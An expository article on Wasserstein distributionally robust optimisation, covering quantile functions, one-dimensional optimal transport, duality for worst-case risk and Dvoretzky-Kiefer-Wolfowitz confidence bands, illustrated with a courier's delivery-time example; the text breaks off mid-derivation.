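# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation: finite-sample confidence bounds from empirical quantile functions

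## The decision problem, distribution shift and the Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions from limited data. The ordinary approach picks the decision with the lowest average loss on past observations. The robust approach considers every probability distribution within a fixed distance, the radius, of the observed data. These distributions form the ambiguity set, and the method picks the decision whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Ambiguity sets defined by distance from the data came decades later, and early versions assumed that the data could take only finitely many values. Mohajerin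 Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) were among those who removed that restriction, in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

The radius is hard to choose. If it is too small, the set can leave out the distribution that will produce the next observation. A radius that is too large makes the decision too cautious, because it protects against distributions that nobody has reason to expect. When the observations are single numbers, we can use the quantile function to justify a radius from the sample at a stated level of confidence.

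### Why past losses understate future ones

The decision θ might be a stock level, a portfolio or the parameters of a predictive model. After someone chooses θ, an uncertain quantity X takes a value, resulting in a loss ℓ(θ, X). If X has probability distribution P, a sensible target is the θ that minimises the expected loss R(θ, P).

Nobody knows P. The decision maker has n independent observations X_1, …, X_n from it, and these define the empirical distribution P_n, which puts weight 1/n on each. Putting P_n in place of P turns the expected loss into an ordinary average:

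R(θ, P_n) = (1/n) [ℓ(θ, X_1) + … + ℓ(θ, X_n)]

Sample-average minimisation chooses the decision θ̂ that minimises this average over θ. Operations researchers call this method sample average approximation, and statisticians call it empirical risk minimisation. The out-of-sample risk of θ̂ is R(θ̂, P), the expected loss on a fresh observation.

For a θ fixed in advance, the sample average equals the true risk in expectation. But θ̂ is chosen using the sample, and the minimisation favours decisions that happen to suit those observations. Let θ* be the best decision under P. The minimum sample average can't exceed the sample average at θ*, which has expected value R(θ*, P). So the minimum is at most R(θ*, P) in expectation, while the true risk of θ̂ is at least R(θ*, P).

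Suppose θ is a single number used to predict X and the loss is the squared error, so that θ̂ is the sample mean. If X has variance σ², the average loss on the sample has expected value (1 − 1/n)σ², and the loss on a new observation has expected value (1 + 1/n)σ². With five observations these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², so the expected loss is 50% higher on a new observation than on the sample, even though both come from the same P.

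Different fields found this effect separately, and Kuhn and colleagues list their names for it: the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, error maximisation in finance, optimisation bias in stochastic programming, and overfitting in statistics and machine learning. They also distinguish excess risk from out-of-sample disappointment. Excess risk is the risk of θ̂ minus the risk of the best possible decision, which is 0.2σ² in the forecasting example. Out-of-sample disappointment is the risk of θ̂ minus its average loss on the sample, which is 0.4σ² in the same example. Operations researchers mostly use disappointment because the best possible decision, like P, is unknown.

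Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that if the set of allowed decisions is compact and the loss varies smoothly enough with θ, the sample minimum and its minimiser converge to the true ones as n grows. Problems arise when n is small and further observations are expensive.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

So far the new observation came from the same distribution as the old ones. Often it doesn't: a model trained on one hospital's patients goes to work in another. Write Q for the distribution met in deployment. In the forecasting example, let Q have the same variance as P but a mean that lies s away. The expected loss on a new observation is then

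σ² + σ²/n + s²

Collecting more data from P drives σ²/n to zero and leaves s² exactly where it was.

For any loss, the gap between deployment risk and average loss on the sample, R(θ̂, Q) − R(θ̂, P_n), splits in the same way into a sampling error, R(θ̂, P) − R(θ̂, P_n), and a shift error, R(θ̂, Q) − R(θ̂, P). The shift error can be negative, for example if Q has a smaller variance than P, but a guarantee must also hold when it is positive.

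The two errors require different evidence. Independent observations from P only give information about the sampling error. Assessing the shift requires either observations from Q or an assumption about how far Q can lie from P, and m observations from Q still yield only an empirical distribution Q_m, which has its own sampling error. Theoretical coverage of the two errors is uneven. Kuhn and colleagues review statistical guarantees for new data from P at length but leave guarantees for a different target distribution to a separate literature.

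### Distribution functions and quantile functions

A courier's last five delivery times, in days, were 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The distribution function F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. For these data, it is zero below 2, steps up by 0.2 at each observation and reaches 1 at x = 9. F(5) is 0.6, and F(5.9) is also 0.6 because no delivery took between 5 and 5.9 days.

The quantile function maps probability levels back to values. For a level u between 0 and 1, F⁻¹(u) is the smallest x with F(x) at least u. A staircase function like F has no ordinary inverse, which is why the definition takes the smallest such x. For the courier, no x has F(x) exactly equal to 0.5, but the smallest x with F(x) at least 0.5 is 5, the median. The full quantile function equals 2 for levels up to 0.2, then 3 up to 0.4, 5 up to 0.6, 6 up to 0.8, and 9 above that. The quantile function of a sample is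 therefore the sorted sample, with each observation covering an interval of levels of length 1/n.

The quantile function satisfies F⁻¹(u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ F(x), a property we use often later. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) uses it to show that if U is uniform between 0 and 1, then F⁻¹(U) has distribution P.

### Transport plans and the definition of the distance

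In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume at the least cost. Here the distribution P is the pile and Q is the ditch. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each place x to each place y. For samples of n observations from P and m from Q, the plan is a table with a row for each observation from P and a column for each observation from Q. Each row must add up to 1/n and each column to 1/m, so that all the mass is moved and each observation from Q receives the right amount. In general, a plan is a joint distribution of a pair (x, y) in which x has distribution P and y has distribution Q.

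Monge's own version sent all the sand at a given spot to a single destination, and that can be impossible. If P has all its mass at 0 and Q has half at −1 and half at 1, the mass at 0 has to split. Leonid Kantorovich's formulation of 1942 permits splitting, and the modern definition uses it. For r ≥ 1 and distributions with finite r-th moments,

W_r(P, Q) = (smallest average of |x − y|^r over all transport plans)^(1/r)

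The root at the end returns the answer to the units of the data, here days. The name honours the mathematician Leonid Vaseršteĭn.

W_r obeys the triangle inequality, so W_r(P_n, Q) ≤ W_r(P_n, P) + W_r(P, Q). Sampling error and shift are therefore measured on the same scale, and their sum bounds the total distance. As Chewi and colleagues point out, the Wasserstein distance also remains finite and informative when a sample is compared with a continuous distribution. Total variation is uninformative in this case because it compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any finite set of points, so every sample is at the maximum total variation distance from every continuous distribution.

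### Why sorting gives the cheapest plan

In the next season the courier's five times were 1, 3, 6, 8 and 15 days. We can find the distance between the two samples by comparing only the 120 one-to-one pairings. On the real line, sorting both samples and pairing smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on gives an optimal pairing without a search.

The reason is a swap argument, which Peyré (2025) gives for any convex cost in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*. Suppose a plan crosses over, sending 6 to 15 and 9 to 8. The moves have lengths 9 and 1, for a total of 10. Uncrossing them sends 6 to 8 and 9 to 15, with lengths 2 and 6, for a total of 8. With squared lengths, the total is 82 for the crossed plan and 40 for the uncrossed one.

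For the general case take x < x′ and y < y′, let d = y′ − y, and write h(s) = |s|^r for the cost of a displacement s. The crossed cost minus the uncrossed cost is

[h(x′ − y) − h(x′ − y′)] − [h(x − y) − h(x − y′)]

Each bracket has the form h(s) − h(s − d), with s = x′ − y in one and the smaller s = x − y in the other. Because h is convex, h(s) − h(s − d) never falls as s rises, so the whole expression is at least zero and uncrossing never increases the transport cost. Undoing the crossings one at a time leaves the sorted pairing. The argument needs r ≥ 1 because for r below 1 the cost is concave in distance, and one long move plus one short one can have a lower total cost than two moves of intermediate length.

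For general distributions, equal ranks become equal quantile levels: the mass at level u of P goes to level u of Q. Manole, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, build their one-dimensional confidence limits on the resulting formula, in which G is the distribution function of Q:

W_r(P, Q) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^r du )^(1/r)

For the courier the integral is a sum of five equal slices.

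| Levels u | First season | Second season | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 36 |

The gaps add up to 10, so W_1 = 10/5 = 2 days. Their squares add up to 42, so W_2 is the square root of 8.4, about 2.9 days. The two means, 5 and 6.6 days, differ by only 1.6 because the fastest delivery got faster while others got slower, and these changes partly cancel. The distances can also be computed for samples of unequal size. With five observations against four, the steps fall at different levels, so the integral has eight slices instead of five.

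### Order 1 as an area

The quantile function is the distribution function with the axes exchanged. The area between F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ is therefore the area between F and G, sliced in the other direction, and at order 1 that area is the distance:

W_1(P, Q) = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

For the courier, the two staircases differ by 0.2 between 1 and 2 days, between 5 and 8, and between 9 and 15, and coincide everywhere else. The area between them is 0.2 × (1 + 3 + 6) = 2 days, as before.

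Chewi and colleagues prove the formula without sorting, by measuring how much mass crosses each point t. P has mass F(t) at or to the left of t and Q has mass G(t) there, so any plan must carry at least |F(t) − G(t)| across t. A unit of mass that travels from x to y crosses every point in between, so a plan's transport cost is the integral over t of the mass it carries across t. This cost is therefore at least the area between F and G. The plan that pairs equal quantile levels carries mass across each t in only one direction, so it carries exactly |F(t) − G(t)| and attains the minimum.

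### How the order weights large displacements

In the courier's data, the slowest delivery accounts for 60% of the sum at order 1, 86% at order 2 and 99% at order 4, where the distance is about 4.0 days. As r grows without limit, W_r approaches the largest gap, 6 days. If every delivery in the second season had taken 2 days longer than its counterpart in the first, the distance would have been 2 days at every order. W_r never decreases as r increases, and how much it rises depends on how unevenly the displacement is spread across deliveries.

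At order 1, one long move counts the same as two moves half as long. A small version of an example from Peyré takes the points 1, 2, 3, 4 to the points 3, 4, 5, 6. One plan moves every point by 2. Another leaves 3 and 4 in place and moves 1 to 5 and 2 to 6. The average displacement is 2 under both plans, but the average squared displacement is 4 under the first and 8 under the second.

If a small mass p has to move a distance D and the rest stays in place, W_r = p^(1/r) D. For example, if 1% of deliveries take 100 days longer, the distance is 1 day at order 1 and 10 days at order 2. A bound of 2 days on the distance therefore allows that change at order 1 but excludes it at order 2, so choosing the order largely means deciding how strictly to limit rare, large changes.

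The order also affects sampling error. If 100 tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, give 55 heads, then mass 0.05 has to travel distance 1. W_1 between the sample and the true distribution is therefore 0.05, W_2 is about 0.22, and the limiting distance W_∞ is 1, as it would be for any sample that did not split exactly evenly. When all values lie in an interval of length D, Manole and colleagues record a bound in the reverse direction: for r ≤ s, W_s is at most W_r^(r/s) D^(1−r/s). Closeness at one finite order therefore implies some closeness at every other finite order, but it can be weaker at higher orders, since the coin example attains the bound exactly.

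### What a 95% confidence statement means

A radius ε computed from data comes with a statement such as "with 95% confidence, W_r(P_n, P) is at most ε". P is fixed and the sample is random, so the statement means that if we repeatedly drew samples of size n from P, the inequality would hold at least 95% of the time. The error probability α is the permitted failure rate, here 0.05, and coverage is the actual success rate.

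Suppose the distribution P of the courier's delivery times is continuous, with median M. Each time falls below M with probability 1/2, so all five fall below it with probability 1/32 and all five fall above it with probability another 1/32. M therefore lies between the smallest and largest observations with probability 15/16, giving a coverage of 93.75% for any continuous P. A sixth observation would raise the coverage to 96.9%. Quantile bands extend this reasoning from the median to all quantile levels at once.

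The five recorded times give the interval from 2 to 9 days. The 93.75% is how often the interval from the smallest to the largest of five observations contains M over repeated samples from P. This particular interval either contains M or doesn't, and assigning a probability to that would require a prior distribution over the possible P, which the calculation didn't use. The 93.75% is also not the share of future deliveries that will take between 2 and 9 days, since the range of five observations covers on average only two thirds of a continuous distribution. It doesn't limit how far the interval can be from M when it misses. It also applies only to P, so if next season's times come from Q, the median of Q may lie anywhere.

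Coverage also depends on assumptions, most importantly that the observations are independent. Manole and colleagues require coverage of at least 1 − α for every pair of distributions in a stated family, at the actual sample sizes and not just in the limit of large samples. With α = 0.05, even the least favourable pair must reach 95%, so for most pairs the true coverage is higher and the interval is wider than necessary. When two 95% statements are combined, both are guaranteed to hold only 90% of the time, because each may fail 5% of the time.

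A 95% interval for R(θ, P) at a θ fixed in advance may not keep its coverage at the decision θ̂, because the same sample was used to compute the interval and choose θ̂. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore seek a bound, computed from the data, that is at least R(θ̂, P) with probability 1 − α over samples, where both the bound and θ̂ vary with the sample. A confidence limit on W_r(P_n, P) can provide this bound. The distance does not depend on θ, so whenever the limit holds, the worst expected loss over distributions within that limit of P_n bounds the true risk of every decision, including θ̂.

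## Wasserstein ambiguity sets and the worst-case risk

A limit ε on the distance between P_n and P leaves many candidates for P. Together they form the Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution:

B_ε(P_n) = { P′ : W_r(P_n, P′) ≤ ε }

Here P′ is any candidate distribution, discrete or continuous. When the data are single numbers, P′ is in the ball if the gap between its quantile function and the sample's, raised to the power r, averages at most ε^r.

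The worst-case risk of a decision θ is the largest expected loss in the ball:

R_ε(θ) = sup { R(θ, P′) : P′ in B_ε(P_n) }

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no expected loss in the ball exceeds. We use it instead of a maximum because sometimes no distribution in the ball attains it. The robust decision minimises R_ε(θ) over θ, which makes this a min-max problem. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as a game. The decision maker picks θ, and then an opponent who knows θ moves the data's probability mass to maximise the expected loss, within a transport budget set by ε. If the budget is zero, the opponent can't move any mass, and the problem reduces to sample-average minimisation. The modeller can also restrict the opponent to a support set, which is the set of possible outcomes.

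Suppose the courier whose last five deliveries took 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 days now has to promise customers a delivery time of θ days. Each promised day costs €0.30 per parcel in lost orders, and each day of lateness costs €1 in compensation:

ℓ(θ, x) = 0.3θ + max(0, x − θ)

If the courier promises 6 days, only the 9-day delivery is late, and the average loss is 1.8 + 3/5 = €2.40. The average loss is €2.50 for a promise of either 5 or 7 days, so 6 days minimises the sample average.

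### Replacing the transport budget with a price

The worst-case risk is hard to compute directly because the Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, most of which no finite list of numbers can describe. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the problem to a finite one using duality, which replaces a constraint with a penalty.

To describe a transport plan out of P_n, we only need to say where the mass 1/n at each observation x_i goes. Let P_i be the distribution of its destinations. The reshaped distribution P′ is then the average of P_1, …, P_n, and the opponent wants to

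maximise the average over i of E[ℓ(θ, Z_i)], subject to the average over i of E|Z_i − x_i|^r being at most ε^r,

where Z_i has distribution P_i. The budget is the only thing that ties the observations together, since mass that travels far from one leaves less to spend on the others.

We now remove the budget and let the opponent maximise the expected loss plus λε^r minus λ times the transport cost, for a fixed λ ≥ 0. Any plan that meets the original budget has transport cost at most ε^r, so its objective value is at least its expected loss. The supremum of the objective over all plans is therefore at least R_ε(θ) for every λ ≥ 0.

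The best score is also much easier to find. Without a shared budget, the opponent can treat each observation separately, and there is no reason to split its mass: all of it should go to the destination z with the highest loss net of the charge. This gives

R_ε(θ) ≤ λε^r + (1/n) Σ_i sup_z [ ℓ(θ, z) − λ|z − x_i|^r ]

for every λ ≥ 0. Choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the dual form of the worst-case risk. According to the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides are then equal for any loss that has a finite average on the data and takes the higher value wherever it jumps.

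The search over distributions is now a search over one price, λ, and one destination z for each of the n data points. Take the courier's promise of 6 days at order 1. If λ is below 1, the opponent gains €1 for each extra day of lateness and pays less than €1 for it, so the score has no upper limit. If λ is at least 1, no move is profitable and every parcel stays where it is. The lowest valid price is therefore λ = 1, which gives R_ε(6) = 2.40 + ε. One worst-case distribution delays only the slowest delivery, by 5ε days, so at ε = 2 that delivery takes 19 days.

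For more complicated losses, the inner searches have to be done by computer. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the loss is the largest of K concave functions of x, each inner search becomes K convex constraints, and the worst-case risk is the value of a finite convex program. When the pieces are straight lines, as in the courier's loss, it is a linear program. The minimisations over θ and λ can then be combined, which leaves a single minimisation instead of a min-max problem. If the solver is stopped early, its result is still an upper bound, because the inequality above holds for every λ ≥ 0, not just the best one.

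### A bound from the slope of the loss

At order 1 there is a simpler bound that needs no optimisation. Suppose that moving x by one unit never changes the loss by more than L, so that |ℓ(θ, x) − ℓ(θ, y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. Take any P′ in the ball and the cheapest plan that carries P_n to P′. Mass that travels from x to y changes the loss by at most L|x − y|, and the average distance travelled is W_1(P_n, P′), which is at most ε. Averaging over the plan gives R(θ, P′) − R(θ, P_n) ≤ Lε. This holds for every P′ in the ball, so

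R_ε(θ) ≤ R(θ, P_n) + Lε

This is an application of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which states that W_1 between two distributions equals the largest difference in expected value over all functions with slope at most 1. In one dimension the theorem follows from the area formula. The difference in the expected value of a function f is the integral of its slope times the gap between the two distribution functions. This integral is largest when f has slope 1 where the gap is positive and −1 where it is negative, and it then equals the area between the distribution functions. So for any two distributions there is a loss with slope at most L whose expected values differ by exactly L times the distance, and the bound can't be improved without using more information about the loss than its steepest slope.

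Since W_1 never exceeds W_r, the ball of order r lies inside the ball of order 1 with the same radius. The bound therefore holds at every order, but it is usually loose at higher orders. With ε = 1, the courier's worst-case risk at order 1 is €3.40. At order 2, delaying only the slowest delivery raises the loss to about €2.85. The opponent does better by delaying the 6-day and 9-day deliveries by 1.58 days each, which raises the loss to €3.03.

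Some losses have no finite L. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider data that all lie at 0 and the loss x². Moving mass ε/ρ from 0 to a distant point ρ gives a distribution at order-1 Wasserstein distance ε from the data, with expected loss (ε/ρ)ρ² = ερ. This grows without limit as ρ grows, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. Jumps cause a milder version of the problem. If the loss is 1 for x above 0 and 0 otherwise, then for every ε > 0 the ambiguity set contains a distribution with all its mass just above 0, and the worst-case risk is 1.

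Squared error works at order 2. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, prove a general result from which it follows that, when x can take any real value, the worst-case squared error is

( √(average squared error on the sample) + ε )²

If the courier forecasts every delivery at 5 days, the average squared error is 6, and a radius of 1 day raises the worst-case average to about 11.9. The opponent attains this worst case by multiplying every observation's distance from 5 by about 1.41.

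### When the slope bound is exact

The 2019 tutorial gives a simple sufficient condition at order 1, which the courier's loss meets: the loss is convex in x, and x can take any real value. L must then be the steepest slope of the loss, not a larger number.

The tutorial also shows that the worst-case risk depends on the range of x. Take a single observation at 0 and the loss max(0, x − 1). On the whole line, the worst-case risk is ε, but no distribution attains it. The opponent approaches it by moving ever smaller amounts of mass ever farther away, so that the first unit of travel, which adds no loss, becomes a smaller share of the distance. If x can't exceed 2, the opponent does best by moving mass ε/2 to the point 2, where the loss is 1. For radii below 2, the worst-case risk is then ε/2, half the slope bound.

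Chu and colleagues replace convexity with a condition on the data points. They measure slopes only along lines that start at an observation, so L is the smallest number with |ℓ(θ, z) − ℓ(θ, x_i)| ≤ L|z − x_i| for every observation x_i and every possible z. The bound is exact if, from each observation, the loss rises at an average rate of almost L on the way to some point at least ε away. To prove this, they construct a bad distribution by moving a fraction ε/d of each observation's mass to such a point, where d is the point's distance from the observation. This moves the mass an average distance of ε and raises the expected loss by almost Lε.

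One of their examples, reduced to one dimension, is a loss that equals 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Its steepest slope is 1/2. With one observation at 0, the worst-case risk is 1/2 + ε/2 until ε = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. With one observation at −3, the opponent has to move probability mass two units before the loss starts to rise, so the highest average increase in loss per unit of distance is 1/4. The worst-case risk is then ε/4 up to ε = 4, and the ordinary slope bound of ε/2 overstates it by a factor of two.

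When the bound is exact, the robust problem is to minimise the average loss plus a penalty Lε, and the penalty changes the decision only if L depends on θ. In the courier's case, L is 1 for every promise, so robustness raises the reported risk of each promise by ε and 6 days remains the best choice at every radius. L does depend on θ when we predict Y by θX, the loss is the absolute error, and the opponent can move only X. A unit change in X then changes the loss by up to |θ|, so the penalty is ε|θ|, which favours coefficients closer to zero. Statisticians used such penalties to reduce overfitting long before anyone derived them from a Wasserstein ball.

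### How the worst-case risk grows with the radius

Suppose the courier writes off any parcel after 15 days, so no delivery time can exceed 15 days. For a promise of 6 days, the opponent first delays the 9-day and 6-day deliveries, which adds €1 per day of delay. Delaying both to 15 days uses an average transport of (6 + 9)/5 = 3 days. Any further budget has to go on parcels that would have arrived early. Delaying the 5-day delivery to 15 days takes 10 days of transport and adds only €9, a rate of €0.90 per day. The rates for the 3-day and 2-day deliveries are about €0.75 and €0.69. These rates are also the optimal values of λ in the dual problem, since λ measures how much the opponent gains per unit of extra budget.

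| Radius ε (days) | Promise of 6 days, no upper limit on times | Promise of 6 days, times at most 15 | Promise of 15 days, times at most 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €2.40 | €2.40 | €4.50 |
| 1 | €3.40 | €3.40 | €4.50 |
| 2 | €4.40 | €4.40 | €4.50 |
| 3 | €5.40 | €5.40 | €4.50 |
| 5 | €7.40 | €7.20 | €4.50 |
| 10 | €12.40 | €10.80 | €4.50 |

With the 15-day limit, the radius does affect the decision. A promise of 15 days always costs €4.50, because no parcel can be late. The best promise is 6 days up to ε = 2.1 and 15 days above that. The courier's next season, with times of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 15 days, lies at order-1 distance 2 from this one. In that season a 6-day promise would have cost €4.00 on average, which is within the worst case of €4.40 for that radius and less than the €4.50 for a 15-day promise. A courier who had set ε = 3 as a precaution would have promised 15 days and paid more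 in both seasons.

### From coverage to a risk guarantee

So far the radius ε has been arbitrary. To give it a statistical meaning, we start from coverage, which requires that W_r(P_n, P) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − α over repeated samples. The radius may depend on the data, provided that this probability accounts for how ε varies from sample to sample.

If the inequality holds for a given sample, then P is in the ball, and the supremum of the expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under P. So R(θ, P) ≤ R_ε(θ). This step uses no statistics and assumes only that the expected losses exist.

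Since the distance doesn't involve θ, the bound holds for all decisions together:

R(θ, P) ≤ R_ε(θ) for every θ, with probability at least 1 − α

That covers a θ chosen after studying the same data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state the result for the robust decision, whose out-of-sample risk is, with the stated probability, at most the optimal value of the min-max problem. In a later survey, Kuhn and colleagues state it for all decisions, so it also applies to the sample-average minimiser, or to a promise that the courier's manager prefers for reasons outside the model. If ε = 1 were a valid 95% limit for the courier, then with 95% confidence the expected cost would be at most €3.40 for a promise of 6 days and, simultaneously, at most €3.50 for a promise of 7 days.

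Separate 95% intervals for 100 possible promises would guarantee nothing about all of them at once, because their permitted failure rates add up. The usual remedies widen the intervals as the set of decisions grows. The survey points out that bounds based on coverage don't depend on the complexity of the loss or of the decision space. But they require the ball to contain P, which means accounting even for features of P that have no effect on the loss.

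The slope bound also limits how pessimistic the guarantee is. At order 1, when the ball contains P, R_ε(θ) is at most R(θ, P_n) + Lε, and R(θ, P_n) is at most R(θ, P) + Lε, so the worst-case risk overstates the true risk by at most 2Lε. Let θ* be the best decision under P and L* the steepest slope of its loss. The true risk of the robust decision is at most its worst-case risk, which is at most the worst-case risk of θ*. That in turn is at most R(θ*, P) + 2L*ε. So the excess risk of the robust decision is at most 2L*ε, however steep the losses of other decisions are.

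The guarantee holds only if the support set includes every value possible under P. If the courier imposes the 15-day limit and parcels sometimes take 20 days, P lies outside the ambiguity set however large ε is. The bound on the distance must use a Wasserstein order at least as high as the ball's, since a small W_1 does not ensure a small W_2. An analyst who tries several radii and keeps the one with the best test results can no longer assume the original coverage.

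Coverage is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the worst-case risk may still exceed the true risk when P lies outside the ball, for example because P differs from the sample mainly in having more fast deliveries. The bound therefore holds at least as often as the ball contains P, and in many cases more often. The argument also applies to a deployment distribution Q, if we have reason to believe that Q lies in the ball.

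### Why Kullback-Leibler balls can't supply the coverage

Before the Wasserstein distance became popular, most work on balls of distributions used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. KL(P′, P_n) is the average, under P′, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability under P′ to its probability under P_n. It is infinite if P′ gives positive probability to any event that has probability zero under P_n.

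P_n gives zero probability to any value outside the sample, so a Kullback-Leibler ball around it contains only reweightings of the sample. For the courier, the opponent can make the 9-day delivery more likely but can't introduce a 10-day one. For a promise of 6 days, the worst-case risk is at most €4.80, the loss when every delivery takes 9 days, and it reaches that value at a radius of log 5, about 1.61. The 2019 tutorial uses the term "black swans" for damaging outcomes unlike any in the sample, and points out that decisions based on these balls don't account for them.

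If P is continuous, it gives the observed values probability zero, so KL(P, P_n) is infinite for every sample. A KL ball of finite radius around P_n therefore never contains P, however large n is.

Reversing the arguments to KL(P_n, P′) doesn't help either. This divergence is finite only if P′ gives positive probability to every observed value, which no continuous distribution does. The reversed ball allows new outcomes, but the divergence doesn't depend on how far away they are. Moving a fraction p of the total mass to an unobserved point gives a divergence of −log(1 − p) whether the new delivery time is 10 days or 10,000. If delivery times have no upper limit, the courier's worst-case risk is therefore infinite at every positive radius.

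The objection does not apply when P has finitely many possible values, so a Kullback-Leibler ball can then serve as a confidence set. There are also guarantees for continuous P. For instance, the survey reports that the reversed ball centred on the sample gives the least conservative upper confidence bound on an expected loss as n grows, if its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Such results bound the expected loss directly and do not require the ball to contain P.

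## Confidence bands for a quantile function

A worst-case risk has a confidence level if the ambiguity set contains P with known probability. For one-dimensional data, we can build such a set by bounding the gap between the distribution function F and its sample version F_n, where F_n(x) is the share of observations at or below x. If P is continuous, the values F(X_1), …, F(X_n) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the largest gap between F_n and F has the same probability distribution for every continuous P. Large gaps are no more likely if F has jumps, so a bound proved for uniform data holds for every P.

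### The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality

For every sample size n, every P and every t > 0,

Pr( sup_x |F_n(x) − F(x)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956. According to Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best leading constant in 1958, and Pascal Massart proved it in 1990. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the band half-width:

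b_n = √( log(2/α) / (2n) )

For α = 0.05 this is 0.043 with 1,000 observations and 0.61 with the courier's five. Halving it takes four times as many observations.

If we only need to bound how far F_n rises above F, the factor 2 disappears and the half-width for n = 1,000 falls to 0.039. Massart's proof of this one-sided version covers error probabilities up to about one half, which is enough for statistical use. Reeve's proof covers all error probabilities.

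Reeve's proof treats the sample as a fair game. Start at the far right, where every observation lies at or below x, and move x to the left so that observations drop out. For a fixed λ > 0, follow the quantity

(1 + λ/F(x))^(nF_n(x)) / (1 + λ)^n

The proof uses a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and whose expected later value, at each stage, equals its present value. The process becomes large wherever F_n(x) is well above F(x), but the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This limits the excess of F_n over F at all x simultaneously, and a suitable λ then gives the one-sided inequality.

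### From distribution functions to quantiles

Suppose |F_n(x) − F(x)| ≤ b_n for all x. Then, for every level u,

F_n⁻¹(u − b_n) ≤ F⁻¹(u) ≤ F_n⁻¹(u + b_n)

The proof uses the rule that F⁻¹(u) ≤ x exactly when u ≤ F(x), which also holds for F_n. For the lower limit, let x = F⁻¹(u). Then F(x) ≥ u, so F_n(x) ≥ u − b_n, and the rule gives F_n⁻¹(u − b_n) ≤ x. For the upper limit, let y = F_n⁻¹(u + b_n). Then F_n(y) ≥ u + b_n, so F(y) ≥ u, and the rule gives F⁻¹(u) ≤ y.

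A single event implies both limits for every u at once, so the quantile band has the full confidence of the original inequality. With 1,000 observations, the 95% band for the true median runs from the 458th to the 543rd smallest observation. Manole and colleagues need a band for each of two samples, so they allow each an error probability of α/2, which raises b_n from 0.043 to 0.047 in this example.

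### One level and all levels

For the median alone, a binomial calculation gives a shorter 95% interval, from about the 469th to the 532nd observation, with a half-width of 0.031. For the 0.99 quantile alone, the half-width is about 0.006, a seventh of the band's.

The shorter intervals, like separate intervals for many decisions, don't all hold at once with 95% confidence. Misses tend to cluster, because a sample with too many large values shifts neighbouring quantiles together, but the probability of at least one miss is still above 5%. A bound on the Wasserstein distance needs limits that hold at every level in the same sample, and so does an analyst who chooses a level after looking at the data.

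### Why the ends are infinite

For u ≤ b_n, the lower limit would be a sample quantile at a level of zero or less, so it must be set to minus infinity unless the smallest possible value is known. Likewise, the upper limit is infinite for u above 1 − b_n. With 1,000 observations, this affects the outer 4.3% of levels on each side. With the courier's five observations, the lower limit is infinite for levels up to 0.61 and the upper limit for levels above 0.39, so no level has two finite limits. It takes at least eight observations to get two finite limits at the median.

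A confidence band that is valid for every distribution on the real line usually can't have a finite upper limit at the highest quantile levels. If a fraction p of P's mass is moved to a very distant point M, a sample of size n from the changed distribution misses M with probability (1 − p)^n. Such a sample looks like one from P without the moved mass, and any finite upper limit the band gives at levels above 1 − p is too low once M is large enough. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the sample misses M 37% of the time. A 95% band can fail at most 5% of the time, so it can have a finite limit in at most 0.05/0.37, or about 14%, of samples from P. Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, state the general bound. For a band with confidence level 1 − α, the probability of a finite limit for the outermost c/n of the distribution is at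 most α(1 − c/n)^(−n).

At n = 1,000, this argument restricts only the outermost 0.3%, while the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band is infinite over 4.3%. A better band could therefore have finite limits over most of that 4.3%. If we know that all values lie between 0 and 1, we can replace the infinite limits with 0 and 1.

### A band that narrows in the tails

The share of observations below x has standard deviation √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). With 1,000 observations this is 0.016 at the median and 0.003 at level 0.99, so a band of constant width is wasteful in the tails. Manole and colleagues propose a second band based on the relative Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality. They state that, with probability at least 1 − α/2, for all x,

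|F_n(x) − F(x)| ≤ ν √( F_n(x)(1 − F_n(x)) ), where ν = √( (16/n) [log(16/α) + log(2n + 1)] )

To invert it, write u for F(x) and p for F_n(x). Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(1 + ν²)p² − (2u + ν²)p + u² ≤ 0

so p must lie between the two roots:

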